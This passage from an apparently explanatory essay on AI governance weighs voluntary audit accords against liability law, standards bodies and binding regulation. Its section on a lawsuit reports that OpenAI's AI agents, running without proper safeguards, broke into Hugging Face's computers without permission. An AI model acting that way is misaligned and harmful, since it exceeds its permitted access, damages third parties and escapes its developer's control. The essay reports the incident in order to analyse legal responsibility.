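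The government is the largest customer, and it can use its buying power to set terms. The Pentagon has already demanded an "any lawful use" clause from its AI suppliers, and federal agencies could require audits the same way. A supplier that knowingly lied about being audited in order to get paid could owe three times the government's losses under the False Claims Act.

### Standards, insurers and negligence

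Technical standards often start as voluntary documents and become hard to avoid. Badly made electrical equipment was starting fires, so in 1894 American insurers backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories. Its tests were privately run, but shops and building inspectors came to expect its mark.

Something similar may be starting in AI. Desai describes a joint offering from the AICPA, the American accountants' body, and AIUC, a company that arranges insurance for AI agents. It combines an established examination of a company's security controls with quarterly technical tests of its agents. If an insurer required this for cover, or charged more without it, failing to meet a private standard would have a financial consequence. But insurers need records of past losses to set a sensible price, and AI agents have a short history. An insurer may instead refuse to cover the losses.

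Courts can also use voluntary standards when they decide whether a company was negligent. A plaintiff generally has to show that the company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and caused their loss. If the six accord companies all hire auditors and a seventh developer doesn't, a victim's lawyer will present the audits as evidence of what a reasonable developer does. The signatories may therefore be setting a standard for Microsoft and Amazon, which didn't sign.

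Following a common practice doesn't protect a company from liability if the practice is too lax. In 1928 two tugboats lost their coal barges in a storm off the American coast. Neither tug had a working radio to pick up the weather warnings, and most tugs at the time had none. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand still ruled against the owners, because an entire industry can lag behind what care requires. A court could likewise decide that all six companies' controls were inadequate, even if each company had met its own minimum standards.

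These routes are usually available only after something has gone wrong, and each requires a person or agency with the money and the right to sue.

### The lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in

On 29 September, the day the six companies signed the accord, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes the complaint, which names both OpenAI's operating company and the foundation connected with it. LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer-crime law by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's computers without permission, or causing someone or something else to do so. It also alleges that OpenAI took or used data and introduced a "computer contaminant".

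Duball calls the case a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of many, but Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, and Bot Mutiny describe it as a suit by an advocacy group. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, reports that the suit seeks a court order against further hacking, which is the most relevant remedy here. OpenAI could not revise such an order by itself and would face penalties for contempt of court if it disobeyed.

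OpenAI didn't tell its models to attack Hugging Face, so LASST relies on a section of California's civil code that took effect in January 2026. Under that section, a company that developed or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The company can still argue that it did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it.

The computer-crime law's knowledge requirement seems likely to be an obstacle for LASST, because OpenAI will presumably answer that it learned of the attack only afterwards. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, LASST alleges that the company knew that hundreds of agents were running without proper safeguards. Even if LASST proves this, knowing that agents lack safeguards is not quite the same as knowing that they are breaking into somebody's servers.

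The case could also fail because a legal nonprofit brought it. The computer-crime law lets the owner of the affected computers or data sue over a loss, and that fits Hugging Face much better than the nonprofit. The court could dismiss the case on that ground without deciding who is responsible for what an agent does.

OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The case was just over two months old in early December, with no reported ruling.

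In July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish the agents' full records so that researchers could study them, and to commit $100 million, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. Neither request was a lawsuit, and OpenAI was free to refuse both.

A victim in Britain might face a similar gap. The law firm Mishcon de Reya argues in *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* that the actions OpenAI described resemble those British computer-crime law ordinarily covers. But Parliament passed that law in 1990 with human hackers in mind, and it is less clear whether it covers a company that was merely careless or reckless in releasing or containing an AI system.

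### The case for voluntary rules

Companies can agree on a voluntary rule quickly. The accord went from Mark Zuckerberg's first idea to signatures in about a week. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but couldn't enforce its rules on general-purpose models until more than five years later. Legislation can move faster, as when California introduced, passed and started to enforce SB 53 within about a year.

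Developers also know more about their models than governments do. Trump made a version of this argument, telling reporters it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". Developers can also replace an obsolete test within a week, which a legislature can't. Small developers also worry, as Desai does, that they might not be able to afford an assurance process designed for the largest companies.

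The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives the accord qualified support on similar grounds. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) describes it as a path towards self-regulation and "in many ways a positive step", but adds that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered.

Voluntary action has also produced benefits. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview and gave defenders a head start, although no law required it to, and a regulator would have struggled to design such a programme in time.

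### The case against, and the replies

Critics answer that holding back a model was in Anthropic's interest as well as the public's, and that promises tend to fail when those interests diverge. Anthropic dropped its own commitment to pause training partly because competitors would have kept training. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that the only way to reduce AI's harms to Americans is "robust legal liability, regulation and fundamentally changing the race dynamics" between developers. Duball quotes him as arguing that developers make unsafe decisions in that race while the public bears the consequences.

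Supporters of the accord can reply that it deals with this problem, because rivals who make the same promise at the same time don't put themselves at a disadvantage. That works only if each company can see that the others are keeping their word, but the accord sends audit reports to each company's own board. It also leaves out Microsoft, Amazon and every foreign developer. An American statute could cover Microsoft and Amazon, but it would have less effect on a Chinese company that published its weights from abroad, so legislation doesn't remove competitive pressure either.

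Companies also keep some promises and neglect others, as their uneven scores on the 2023 White House commitments suggest. Wheeler (2026), a former chair of the US communications regulator, objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the new accord lets developers define the scope and scale of their own oversight. His objection also applies to SB 53.

Evidence from the chemical industry supports the critics. After a series of accidents, including the deadly 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, American chemical companies adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Members promised to improve their safety and environmental performance, but at first the programme had no outside checks and no real penalties. *Industry Self-Regulation without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that members were improving more slowly than comparable companies outside the programme, and concluded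 that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions. Membership may have improved some companies' reputations without requiring much extra work.

Self-regulation worked better in the nuclear industry. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American power companies founded an institute to inspect each other's plants. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees credits it with large safety improvements. The inspectors understood reactors, and company heads saw how their plants compared with their rivals' and knew that another accident anywhere could close the whole industry. But a federal regulator could also shut down a plant, and Rees thought the institute's effectiveness depended on that power.

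Pascal's "only way" is therefore too strong, and so is the claim that expertise makes outside enforcement unnecessary. AI developers share some of the nuclear industry's fear that one company's disaster would hurt them all, but they don't yet have a comparable regulator.

Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a standards body that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had suggested in July that it resemble FINRA, the body that oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA is private and the industry pays for it, but the law generally requires firms that deal with the public to join. It can fine or expel them, and a federal agency supervises its rules. A similar body for AI could have all six elements, though Congress would probably have to require companies to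 join.

The lack of a remedy for outsiders is harder for defenders of voluntary rules to answer. The accord gives Hugging Face no rights. Defenders can point out that ordinary law already covers hacking and negligence, but LASST's case shows how uncertain a remedy under that law is when an AI agent does the damage.

### When the label is wrong

The "voluntary" framework that President Trump ordered in June 2026 puts more pressure on developers than the accord does, because they have seen the Commerce Department force a model offline. It still isn't an enforceable standard in the full sense, because outsiders can't read what it requires of developers or how compliance is measured. In September, a group of advocacy organisations asked Trump to publish the framework (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

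Promises made under threat may also be less likely to last. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied American factories that had committed to police their own compliance with air-pollution law. Factories were more likely to follow through if regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily, but less likely if they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of sanctions. An AI company that agrees to an audit because the president is watching may lose interest in it once he stops paying attention.

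New York City has a binding law that employers can often ignore. Since July 2023, the city has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit each year and publish a summary. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted an audit. Some of the others may not have used a tool the law covers, but an outsider can't tell, because each employer decides for itself whether the law applies.

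The city's enforcement agency relied mainly on complaints and received very few, which is unsurprising because applicants rarely know that software has rejected them. In December 2025, the New York state comptroller reported that the agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

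A study of workplace safety in California suggests how much difference those missing inspections might have made. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared workplaces that the state had chosen at random for inspection with similar ones it had not. The same safety rules applied to both groups, but injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others.
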